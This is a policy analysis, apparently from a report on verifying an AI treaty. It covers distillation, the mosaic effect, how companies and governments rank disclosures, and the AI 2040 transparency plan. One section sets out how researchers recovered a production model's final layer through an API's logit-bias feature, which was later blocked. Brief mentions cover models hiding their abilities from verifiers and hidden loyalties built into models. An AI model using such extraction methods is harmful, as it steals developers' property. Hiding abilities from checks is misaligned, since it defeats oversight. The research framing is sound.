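### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also gain from a model without access to its weights, by distilling it. The original method of distillation uses the stronger model's probability for every possible next token, which reveals more than the chosen token alone. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that commercial interfaces don't expose enough information for this, so developers train on the model's text instead. A verifier with access to the full probabilities could use the original method.

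In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe shared subscriptions, resellers that hide who the customer is, and attempts to extract the models' reasoning. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House had made a similar accusation in April and warned that distillation can remove a model's guardrails.

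The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. Some of the detail is imprecise. They list GPT-5 among the models used to train DeepSeek's V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so it can only have contributed to later versions.

Others think distillation explains much less of Chinese progress. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but says they are far from the main driver. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese documents that show increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers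 called it one factor among several. Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal and is common elsewhere.

The number of tokens can't settle this. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a small set of good reasoning examples can be worth far more than its size suggests. The Chinese companies have a strong motive to distil. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, combined. But the Chinese companies may need American interfaces less than before. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers and may be easier to distil from.

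Under a treaty, exposure would depend partly on how much the verifier queries the model. A verifier that asked 10,000 questions and received 1,000 tokens for each would collect 10 million tokens, or 1% of a billion. If the model is public, a rival can already buy those answers. The exposure is greater for an unreleased model, but the prover could reduce it by withholding the model's reasoning or having a sealed machine grade the answers.

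The agencies advise developers to defend against distillation by subtly altering their models' answers to suspected distillers, which conflicts with verification. A verifier sending thousands of unusual questions might be mistaken for a distiller and receive altered answers, so it would not be testing the real model. The developer would have to exempt the verifier and prove that it had done so, for example by replaying a sample of the answers.

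### Recovering weights through an interface

Some interfaces have leaked actual weights. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = W × internal numbers

W is the model's final layer, a table of weights with one row for each token. It converts a list of internal numbers into a list of scores, one for each token. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's width, may contain only a few thousand. Every list of scores can therefore be built by scaling and adding a fixed set of independent lists, no more numerous than the width. An observer who collects enough lists of scores can find the width by counting how many are independent.

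Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of two small models, Ada and Babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost under $2,000.

OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let users add a bonus to the score of any token. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by pushing different tokens to the top in turn. After they reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

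The final layer is a small part of a large model. In a trillion-weight model with a width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 200,000, it would hold 2 billion weights, or 0.2% of the total. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the pattern of scores can also reveal a narrow section beneath the final layer.

A treaty could reopen this leak by giving a verifier the probabilities that companies now withhold. Checking a perplexity limit requires only the probability the model gives to each actual next token in a test text. But a verifier that could choose the text might repeat one prompt with a different next token each time and rebuild the full list of probabilities. It would be safer if both sides agreed on how to select the text and a sealed machine reported only whether the model breaks the limit.

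Activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, could reveal much more. Much of a layer's work is multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the table takes in 10,000 numbers, 10,000 independent pairs of inputs and outputs are enough to calculate every weight in it. Unlimited access to detailed activations could therefore let a verifier copy large parts of the model. A cap on outgoing data helps here too, because it limits how much information the verifier can take away. Thiergart and colleagues would keep all research on a model's internal workings inside the enclave. A verifier looking for signs that a model hides its abilities could run its program there and take out only the finding.

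## What low-sensitivity data reveal when combined

A treaty would probably rely on several measures at once, so a verifier might hold chip counts, power readings and compute totals for the same site. Each may expose little, but someone with all of them can sometimes calculate a secret that none of them contains, which is called the mosaic effect. For example, a compute total and a model's test scores together indicate the developer's efficiency.

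### Origins in US secrecy law

The idea comes from American court cases about intelligence. In 1972 an appeals court observed in *United States v. Marchetti* that a fact may look trivial to an outsider but matter greatly to someone who knows the context. A few years later, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency and other agencies over the interception of their international messages. The government refused to confirm or deny whose messages it had intercepted.

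In *Halkin v. Helms*, Judge Robb (1978) accepted that even saying whether each plaintiff's messages had been intercepted could do harm. A foreign government that had written to several plaintiffs could compare the intercepted messages with the missed ones and work out which circuits the agency monitored. Robb likened intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of innocuous pieces. The court let the government withhold the answer, even for a programme that a lower court had thought too widely known to justify such secrecy.

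Agencies later used the same argument against requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen, then a Yale law student, examined the theory's history and found it essentially valid, but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he warned that the reasoning "could be extended to apply to pretty much anything". His worst example was a government decision to close a whole class of deportation hearings without considering each hearing's risk. Up to then, the government had lost only one mosaic case under the Act, over summary statistics on a type of FBI search warrant. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) says the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that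 people usually offer it as an argument.

A state could refuse any inspection by arguing that the data might reveal a secret when combined with other data, because it can always imagine some future combination. *Compilation*, a NASA regulation, sets a narrower test. It lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items only if the collection reveals an additional relationship that merits classification and that the separate items do not reveal. A treaty could adopt a similar rule and require an objecting prover to name the secret and show how a rival would derive it.

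### The leaked nuclear declaration

Arms control offers one well-documented example, though it is weaker than it first appears. In May 2009, the US Government Printing Office mistakenly published a 266-page draft of the country's first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access. Most of the nuclear information was already public, but *Managing Sensitive Information* (GAO, 2009) reports that officials from all the agencies that compiled the draft said putting the information in one document made it sensitive. Nearly every page carried the IAEA's highest confidentiality marking.

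That marking is poor evidence of a mosaic effect, because the agency's software added it automatically. The whole document was unclassified under US law, and the Department of Energy and the nuclear regulator had already restricted their contributions to official use. Some details were also sensitive on their own, such as how much commercial plants actually produced each year, because the public knew only the licensed amount. Officials saw no sign that the leak had damaged national security, and the Department of Energy did not increase security at any site.

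In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991), a classification officer at Oak Ridge, disputes the practice of classifying compilations at all. Quist points out that if every item is open, a rival can collect the items too, and concludes that officials should identify and protect the key ones. The Atomic Energy Commission gave similar advice in 1959. One shipping record might show only a small quantity of material, but many together could reveal total production. The Commission wanted enough individual records classified at the higher level so that nobody could work out the total from the rest.

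### Inferring the batch size of a training run

A rival can estimate the batch size of a training run from a chip count, a power reading and an outside guess at the model's size:

1. The owner declares 100,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. That speed is realistic, since DeepSeek's chips averaged 3.4 × 10^14 when training V3.
2. A power meter shows one training step per second, so each step takes 4 × 10^19 FLOP.
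3. A step costs about 6 × parameters used per token × tokens in the batch. Parameters × tokens is therefore 4 × 10^19 ÷ 6, or about 7 × 10^18.
4. Outsiders estimate that the model uses 10^11 parameters per token. The batch then contains about 7 × 10^7 tokens.

Knowing the batch size could spare a rival some of the tests developers run to choose one. The meter would also show how long the run lasted. If it lasted a week, the model processed about 40 trillion tokens, or 400 for each parameter it uses per token.

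All the inputs are approximate. The errors below are illustrative, and a factor of 2 means the true value could be half or twice the estimate.

| Input | Error factor | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the run | 1.05 | Some declared chips are broken or doing other work |
| Useful speed per chip | 1.3 | The developer keeps its utilisation secret |
| Steps per second | 1.02 | Small variations mostly average out over several minutes |
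| The 6 in the formula | 1.15 | It leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another |
| Parameters per token | 2 | Outsiders are guessing |

The calculation only multiplies and divides, so an error in any input changes the batch size by the same factor. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel:

ln(total error factor) = √[(ln 1.05)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.02)² + (ln 1.15)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 0.76

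The total error factor is about 2.1, which puts the batch between roughly 3 × 10^7 and 1.4 × 10^8 tokens. The product of parameters and tokens is more certain, at 5 × 10^18 to 9 × 10^18, because it does not depend on the outside guess. The number of tokens per parameter is less certain because the guess enters that calculation twice, so a twofold error in the guess becomes a fourfold error in the result.

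A rival could also misread the meter. If the chips pause to exchange results twice in each step, pauses one second apart mean that a step takes two seconds, and a rival who assumed one pause per step would estimate half the true batch size. Kimpson and colleagues note that the hardware problems that make the rhythm drift can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for hours. The chips then do less useful work per second, so a rival who assumed their normal speed would overestimate the batch.

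### Why exposures do not add up

For two readings, A and B, the exposure formula becomes:

I(X;A,B | R) = I(X;A | R) + I(X;B | A,R)

The last term is what B reveals to someone who already has A. It can be larger or smaller than what B reveals alone.

Suppose a rival knows that a site has either 50,000 or 100,000 chips and that the batch contains either 33 million or 67 million tokens. All four combinations are equally likely, and chip speed and model size are as before.

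| Chips | Tokens in the batch | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 33 million | 1 |
| 100,000 | 33 million | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 67 million | 2 |
| 100,000 | 67 million | 1 |

The chip count alone reveals nothing about the batch, and the step time alone reveals half a bit on average, because only step times of half a second or two seconds identify the batch. Together, the two measures always identify it, revealing one bit. A list that ranked them separately would count only half a bit in total.

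Measures can also overlap. An electricity meter and a cooling sensor both indicate a site's load, so a rival who has readings from one learns little from the other. How much a measure exposes therefore depends on what else the verifier collects, and its place in a ranking can change when the treaty adds another measure.

The set also includes public information. If the developer published the exact number of parameters per token, the error factor for the batch would fall from 2.1 to 1.4 without the verifier collecting anything new. The same power meter would therefore reveal more about batch sizes at a company that publishes its models, as DeepSeek does, than at one that keeps its models' sizes secret.

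This complicates the case for the redundant layers that Baker and colleagues recommend, because each independent source may also give a rival another equation.

### Defences and their cost to the verifier

Coarser figures help only if they blur an input that matters. The effect on the batch estimate is easy to calculate:

| What the rival knows | Error factor for the batch |
|---|---|
| All inputs as in the example | 2.1 |
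| The same, but the chip count only to within a factor of 1.5 | 2.4 |
| The exact number of parameters per token | 1.4 |
| Exact parameters, but a rough chip count | 1.7 |
| Exact parameters, but only that there are 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second | 1.9 |

Blurring the chip count that much barely hinders the rival in the original example, because most of the rival's error already comes from guessing the number of parameters. It would hinder the verifier more, because its upper bound on the site's training compute could be off by half. Hiding the step rate gives better protection once the model's size is public. However, a verifier that received only 15-minute power averages could no longer detect training by the rhythm of its power use.

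Random noise has a different weakness because it averages out. If a device added a new random error of about 20% to each daily figure for the same quantity, the average of 100 days would be accurate to about 2%. To prevent this, the device would have to keep the same error throughout or release only a few figures. Near a compute cap, the remaining error would force the verifier to tolerate some violations or accuse some compliant developers. The prover could not be allowed to choose the noise, because it could pick an error that hid a violation.

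The verifier could give chip counts to one team and power readings to another, but then neither team could compare the two. If a site declared 100,000 chips that should draw 140 megawatts but it drew 170, the difference would suggest more than 20,000 undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues' sensor layer relies on a similar comparison, between declared computing and a total estimated from physical readings.

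Separation also fails if the teams talk to each other. Quist describes a related problem in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), in which a reporter requested readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. An Army regulation described a single unit's rating as unclassified, and the trial court observed that different people could each request one. The Army replied that it would notice such an attempt early, and won on appeal. Under a treaty, if both teams reported to the same rival government, nobody would be in a position to notice them combining their data, so separate teams make more sense inside a neutral agency.

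A sealed machine can compare the data without giving anyone the inputs. It could take in the chip list, the meter readings and the declared work, and report once a day whether they agree. A year of yes-or-no answers contains at most 365 bits. If the machine raised an alarm at random on one day in a thousand, the answers would carry only about four bits a year. However, the verifier would lose the chance to notice a violation that nobody thought to program a check for. Baker and colleagues also say that small clusters that both sides can secure still need to be built.

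Retention limits prevent a verifier from combining old readings with facts that become public later. If it deletes step rates after a month, it can't use them when the developer publishes the model's size a year later. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) already has similar rules. It tells inspectors not to seek, record or retain confidential information that is irrelevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, 2017). Its guidance also allows site plans, process diagrams and customer lists to stay at the plant, where inspectors can use them only during their visit (OPCW, 2008). Deleting readings and leaving documents on site both give a verifier less to re-examine if it becomes suspicious later, and neither stops people from remembering a figure like "one step per second".

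Quist's advice to protect the key piece suggests withholding the step rate. The verifier needs the chip count for many other checks, and no treaty can control what outsiders guess about a model's size. But the verifier does not need the step rate itself, so a sealed meter that reports only alarms would protect the batch size with little loss to verification. A rival could still estimate the number of training tokens, because ordinary electricity data can show how long the run lasted.

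### What a rival's spies may already know

For chip counts, it is often reasonable to object that a rival's intelligence service will find the missing data anyway. A rival that had already used satellite images and sales records to estimate the count to within a factor of 1.5 would gain little from the declaration. In the example, its error factor for the batch would fall from 2.4 to 2.1.

The objection is much weaker for the step rate. Satellite images don't show it, so a rival would need an informant or a sensor on the site's power supply. Good intelligence can also make a treaty reading more revealing. In the example with four combinations, the step time gives half a bit of information to a rival who doesn't know the chip count, but a full bit to one who does. A reading adds nothing only if the rival can already work out its value just as accurately.

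Forcing a rival to spy for a piece of information also has some value, because spying takes money and people and may fail. Quist accepts this as a reason to classify scientific data that would take substantial resources to reproduce, but rejects it for mere compilations of public facts.

Provers rarely know what a rival's spies have found, but they can follow Quist's rule for people who classify information, which is to assume that the reader is an expert who knows everything already published on the subject. An AI developer would assume that the rival has the permits, the satellite images and a fair guess at the model's size, then check what the rival could calculate by adding each new reading.

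## Why companies and governments rank disclosures differently

States would sign a treaty on AI limits, but companies own most of the chips and models that verifiers would check. A disclosure that a government barely minds may do serious harm to a company, and vice versa. Companies don't publish rankings of their secrets, but their comments on proposed laws, their court cases and their choices about what to publish give some evidence of what they most want to hide.

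### The US reporting proposal of 2024

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American companies report to it every quarter on their largest AI projects (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have covered training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have covered computing clusters with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples. A company would first notify the department of what it had done or planned for the next six months, then have 30 days to answer questions.

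The department wanted to know:

- where the clusters were and how much computing power each had
- what training the company was doing or planning, and how it protected that work
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm

The red-team results would cover a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence events and self-replicate. The department called the information "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act.

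Three trade associations replied in October 2024, and all began with the workload. The department had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, said this "vastly underestimates" the effort. Both it and SIIA (2024), an association of software and information companies, asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), because each report would involve engineers, testers, sales forecasters and lawyers.

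The workload is a weak reason to oppose the rule. Even ten times the department's estimate would take about two full-time employees, at companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

The associations also worried about who else might obtain the reports. All three wanted the reports protected from Freedom of Information Act requests. CCIA and SIIA objected to the plan to collect notifications by email. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and asked for an isolated system with strict access controls.

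None of the three asked the department to drop cluster locations, computing power or the ownership of weights from the reports. SIIA asked for fewer questions but didn't name any of these items. SIIA and CCIA wanted a standard way to count computing operations. SIIA also wanted room to explain test results, arguing that benchmarks are imperfect and that outside evaluators can't usually decide whether a model is fit to release.

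ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued that performance would be a better trigger for reporting than compute. That would make the rule more intrusive in one respect, since a company would have to measure an unreleased model's abilities to find out whether it had to report. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked for more reporting, a confidential channel for employees and a chip registry.

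In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the rule was based, before the department had finalized the rule. Some companies had already given the government similar information privately, in response to a compulsory survey the department had sent developers a year earlier.

### Frontier laws in California, New York and Europe

California's frontier model law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, objecting more to having many sets of rules than to disclosing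 any particular fact.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. A political fund whose donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman had announced a campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. It argued publicly that state laws would create a patchwork of rules and slow American companies down. Neither law requires developers to publish their training code or data mixture, so the opposition is poor evidence of how much those secrets are worth.

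The European Union's AI Act requires more technical detail and varies what must be disclosed by recipient. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. Under the official template, they name large public datasets and list the web domains from which they took the most text. They must also document the model, including its training compute and energy use, and provide this documentation to the authorities on request. Businesses that build on the model receive a shorter version. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules since August 2026.

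Most large American developers signed the voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which involves giving regulators risk assessments, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It was apparently more willing to discuss its models' dangers with a regulator than to make commitments about its data.

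### The lawsuit over training data

xAI has also gone to court over data. A California law known as AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists what the summary must cover. Its twelve topics include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

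xAI sued California's attorney general over the state's training data law on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that its datasets are valuable because they are secret, and has since added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. Patel and Han's results on the value of newer data make this plausible for a detailed list.

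The company argues that the law is unconstitutional because it compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague. The vagueness claim has some merit. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that the law doesn't define how much a "high-level" summary must disclose and that nobody has issued guidance.

California replies that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state, arguing that the law informs users and doesn't seem to place an undue burden on xAI's speech. A district judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. xAI appealed, and at the hearing on 18 November one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still publish.

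Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had released the summaries the law requires. OpenAI's groups the data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and xAI's uses similarly broad groups. A rival would have guessed most of these groups, and neither summary gives their proportions. xAI has so far satisfied the law, at least in its own view, without giving away much, so the lawsuit is mainly about what California might demand later.

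### What a protest proves

A company that fights a disclosure may be protecting a valuable secret, but it may also be trying to save money, avoid lawsuits or prevent a precedent. Any of these other motives could apply to xAI. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind xAI's chatbot, alleging that they trained it on pirated books. Naming a source of data could help a plaintiff even if it were useless to a competitor. Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that a win for xAI could weaken transparency laws across the United States. In April 2026 the company also challenged Colorado's AI Act, so its objections go beyond training data.

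A better test of sensitivity is whether those who object to disclosure would still object if only a trusted regulator received the information. Another is whether a competitor voluntarily publishes the same information.

| Item | Main objections | What companies do voluntarily | How far secrecy explains the objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Rivals would copy the sources; the rules are vague | Publish broad categories, rarely proportions | Partly; copyright liability is also a strong motive |
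| Compute | Frequent reports are costly; counting methods differ | Some publish exact totals, most don't | Weakly in the 2024 comments |
| Security details | Email is unsafe; the public might obtain the reports | Describe general policies, not defences in detail | Strongly |
| Test results | Benchmarks and questions are too rigid | Publish many results when they release a model | Weakly for released models |

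Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 405B shows how much one company was willing to publish about compute. It gives the chip (Nvidia's H100), the time (30.84 million chip-hours) and the rated power (700 watts per chip). Anyone can multiply these to estimate the chips' energy use at about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. Meta also disclosed the training compute, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a rival can work out the average speed of each chip:

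3.8 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ (30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second

Meta's disclosures revealed that it ran its H100s at about 35% of their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, a utilisation figure that many developers keep secret. They also revealed enough to estimate Meta's electricity bill.

Meta also released its model's weights, so it had less to lose than a company that sells access to its model. When a company publishes information voluntarily, it shows that it can tolerate the disclosure, but other companies may not be able to. Anthropic said that even its statement about compute, which was much vaguer than Meta's, put it at a disadvantage.

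The order of complaints in the 2024 comments can also be misleading. If an hour of expert time costs $300, replacing four reports a year with one would save at most 250 of the 333 hours, or $75,000. If the reports contained a secret worth $200 million to a competitor, and a safer submission system cut the chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, that system would be worth $8 million, about a hundred times as much. If the reports did hold such secrets, the associations should have put security first. Perhaps the companies didn't expect to report anything that valuable, or perhaps the associations led with the request they thought easiest to win.

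### What governments guard

A government's priorities show in what it exempts from its own transparency rules and what it forbids companies to export.

Military and intelligence uses of AI are among the most sensitive things to disclose. AB 2013 exempts national security, military and defence systems that only a federal body can use. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU also exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection from its energy reporting, even though the Commission keeps each site's report confidential. A rival that learned what a military or intelligence system did could prepare for it, and even the system's existence may be secret.

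States also care about where their strategic computing is and how much they have in total. A company with 100,000 chips thinks of them as capacity to sell, but a defence ministry may see them as the means to run cyber operations or analyse intelligence in a war. The 2024 proposal required companies to report the location and computing power of their chips to their own government, which could hardly plan the country's defence without that information. The government would be much more reluctant to give a rival the same list with its military sites included.

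Governments also worry about the spread of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as the first US restriction on exporting model weights. The restriction applied to models above a compute threshold and exempted published weights. The rule also capped chip sales to most countries and kept the ban on selling advanced chips to China and Russia.

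The Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era AI export controls four months later. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), officials said the controls would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed diplomatic relations. They also promised tighter controls on chips. The two administrations agreed that China's access to chips mattered but disagreed about how much burden to put on everyone else. A government's ranking of disclosures can change with an election, but a treaty may have to last for decades.

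Governments have less reason to guard data mixtures, and the diffusion rule placed no comparable limit on them. This may be a mistake if data account for as much of the industry's progress as Patel and Han's small experiments suggest. Training methods get more attention. In a report on protecting algorithmic insights, RAND argues that stealing these methods could save an adversary years of work and that some of them might lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities. It therefore treats them as a matter of national security as well as commerce.

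### Who minds which recipient

The same fact can be harmless if a regulator learns it and damaging if a competitor does. The ratings below are judgements about how much a company or its home government would mind each recipient learning an item. "Regulator" means a regulator in the company's own country.

| Item | Company: regulator | Company: competitor | Company: rival state | Government: regulator | Government: competitor | Government: rival state |
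|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location and size of strategic sites | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Military or intelligence use | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Compute of each training run | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Data mixture | Medium | High | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Training methods | Medium | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| Security details | Medium | Medium | High | Low | Medium | High |
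| Dangerous abilities found in tests | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Unpublished weights | High | High | High | Medium | High | High |

The data mixture and site location rows show the clearest reversal. A company would usually rather disclose an address than its data mixture, because a competitor can't do much with the address but could use the mixture to train a better model. The company will also have to reveal the address once construction starts, even if local officials have signed a non-disclosure agreement. A government doesn't lose much if one domestic company copies another's data, and consumers may benefit. But a rival state that learns the location of a military cluster can target it.

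A company has to treat disclosing commercial secrets to a rival state as at least as harmful as disclosing them to a competitor, because the state might pass them to its own companies.

Companies and governments also have different concerns about test results that reveal dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can design a biological weapon. The developer may worry most that its home regulator will delay the release. The government wants to be told about the finding, as the 2024 proposal shows, but would not want a rival or a terrorist group to see how the model did it. Reporting the result only as "pass" or "fail" would keep the method hidden.

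How companies and governments disagree about disclosing model weights depends on the company's business. Meta and DeepSeek have published weights to attract users and developers, while a government may be more secretive because it worries about who else will run them.

The home regulator is also not always the last recipient. Someone may steal the information or obtain it through a legal request, so a company has to consider the later readers too:

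expected cost = cost if the regulator knows + (chance of a leak × cost if a competitor knows)

If a company discloses a $200 million secret to a regulator that does no harm with it, a 5% chance of a leak gives the disclosure an expected cost of $10 million. This explains why the trade associations could accept reporting in principle while asking about email and public records. It also explains why companies may accept embedded evaluators under contract but refuse to show the same evidence to a foreign government.

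Governments, not companies, negotiate treaties, so a government might protect its military sites by offering access to companies' training logs instead of exact site declarations. This would expose less of the state's sensitive information but more of the companies', giving the companies good reason to lobby against ratification. A company would prefer to declare exact sites and withhold the logs, but the defence ministry might veto that.

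### The case for publishing algorithms

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes AI forecasts, rejects much of this ranking. In July 2026 it published "AI 2040", a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together and slow it down until they can make it safe. The group favours a version it calls total research transparency, which would make nearly all AI research public, including the algorithms that companies guard most closely.

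The plan sets three conditions for any level of openness. Each government must be able to see, without relying on trust, how the other uses its computing. The weights must be safe even from attacks by states. The public must keep access to frontier models. The group describes four regimes, the fourth of which belongs to a separate plan that halts development.

Under total research transparency, companies would do their research in special data centres where American and Chinese monitors log everything. Outsiders could read the code and results, buy computing time there and run their own experiments on unfinished models. Weights, much of the training data and some settings would stay in a closed database that no person could read directly. The sites could send out only about one megabyte per second, and a public archive would keep a copy of everything they sent. At that rate, a one-terabyte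 model could leak in about 12 days, but a thief would have to outbid other users for the link, and the stolen file would appear in the archive.

Filtered transparency would put the researchers inside a guarded boundary, along with auditors from both countries. Nothing could leave except reports that both sides had approved, weights going to data centres that serve users, and the researchers themselves, who would take home the ideas they remembered.

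Algorithmic security would close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site, unable to leave or send messages. Outsiders would have to trust the auditors, because the auditors could tell them so little.

A ban on large-scale AI research would remove the need to inspect research. States could enforce it with compute declarations and physical inspections, much as MIRI proposes.

The group estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three regimes. It calls these estimates very rough, says its members are not security experts, and invites forecasts from people who are. The estimated leak is below 100% even when research is public, because some progress comes from better datasets, which would stay private.

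The estimates are easier to judge when converted into how much a secret project would gain. RAND estimates that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by roughly three each year. If a share f of that progress leaks, measured on a logarithmic scale, a secret project that does no research of its own multiplies its effective compute by 3^f each year.

| Regime | Estimated share that leaks | Secret project's gain after one year | After three years |
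|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 2.1 times | 9.1 times |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1.7 times | 4.7 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Ban on large-scale research | No estimate, since little new would exist to leak | – | – |

The differences are large, but the group's main defence is to slow algorithmic research. If progress fell to 1.5-fold a year, a secret project would gain only 2.3-fold in three years under total transparency, half of what it would gain under filtered transparency at the present pace. The group also expects secret projects to be short of chips. In its scenario, such a project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Even a ninefold gain would not close that gap, though it could matter a great deal if the project aimed to build one dangerous system rather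 than a whole industry.

### Why make the secrets public

The group mainly argues that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Officials deciding whether a new training method is safe can currently consult few experts who have seen the evidence, and most of those experts work for the companies concerned. If the research were public, academics and competitors could check a company's safety argument and point out its mistakes, without having to guess in advance which questions to ask.

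Openness would also change what companies compete for. Many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning in plain language, but each company has an incentive to try designs that make the reasoning unreadable, in case a rival does so first. If any improvement became public immediately, developing these designs would give a company little advantage. Companies could also see that none of their rivals were trying them.

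Publishing the logs would simplify verification because thousands of outsiders could search them for violations, and a cheat couldn't predict what all of them would look for. Publishing the training process would make it harder for a company or government to build a hidden loyalty into a model. It would also help other companies and countries catch up, which the group counts as protection against any one of them gaining too much power.

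A leading company would object to this last advantage. If developer A is three times as efficient as developer B, publication lets B catch up and A gets little in return. A typical company might gain about as much as it loses, because it would receive others' methods in exchange for its own. The United States would similarly give up part of its lead over China. The group expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the idea. It also concedes that total openness might discourage companies from running tests whose results could embarrass them.

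Secrecy may also be worth more than the estimates imply if a future method needs little compute. Chip limits would then constrain a secret project less, and one published idea could matter more than years of ordinary progress.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but finds other faults in the plan. Each country could destroy the other's computing, though it would lose its own as a result, and the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before that point. In one of the plan's scenes, the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other over a new training method. The lack of a procedure is a serious obstacle for governments that rank the location of strategic computing among their most sensitive secrets, because they would be revealing that location to a rival with no agreed way to resolve a dispute.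 One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present, and invited proposals for a better one.

The critic also doubts that China would want such an invasive deal, since China may not believe it is losing. The author accepts that this would weaken China's motive but notes that it would strengthen America's, because the country that is falling behind has more reason to negotiate.

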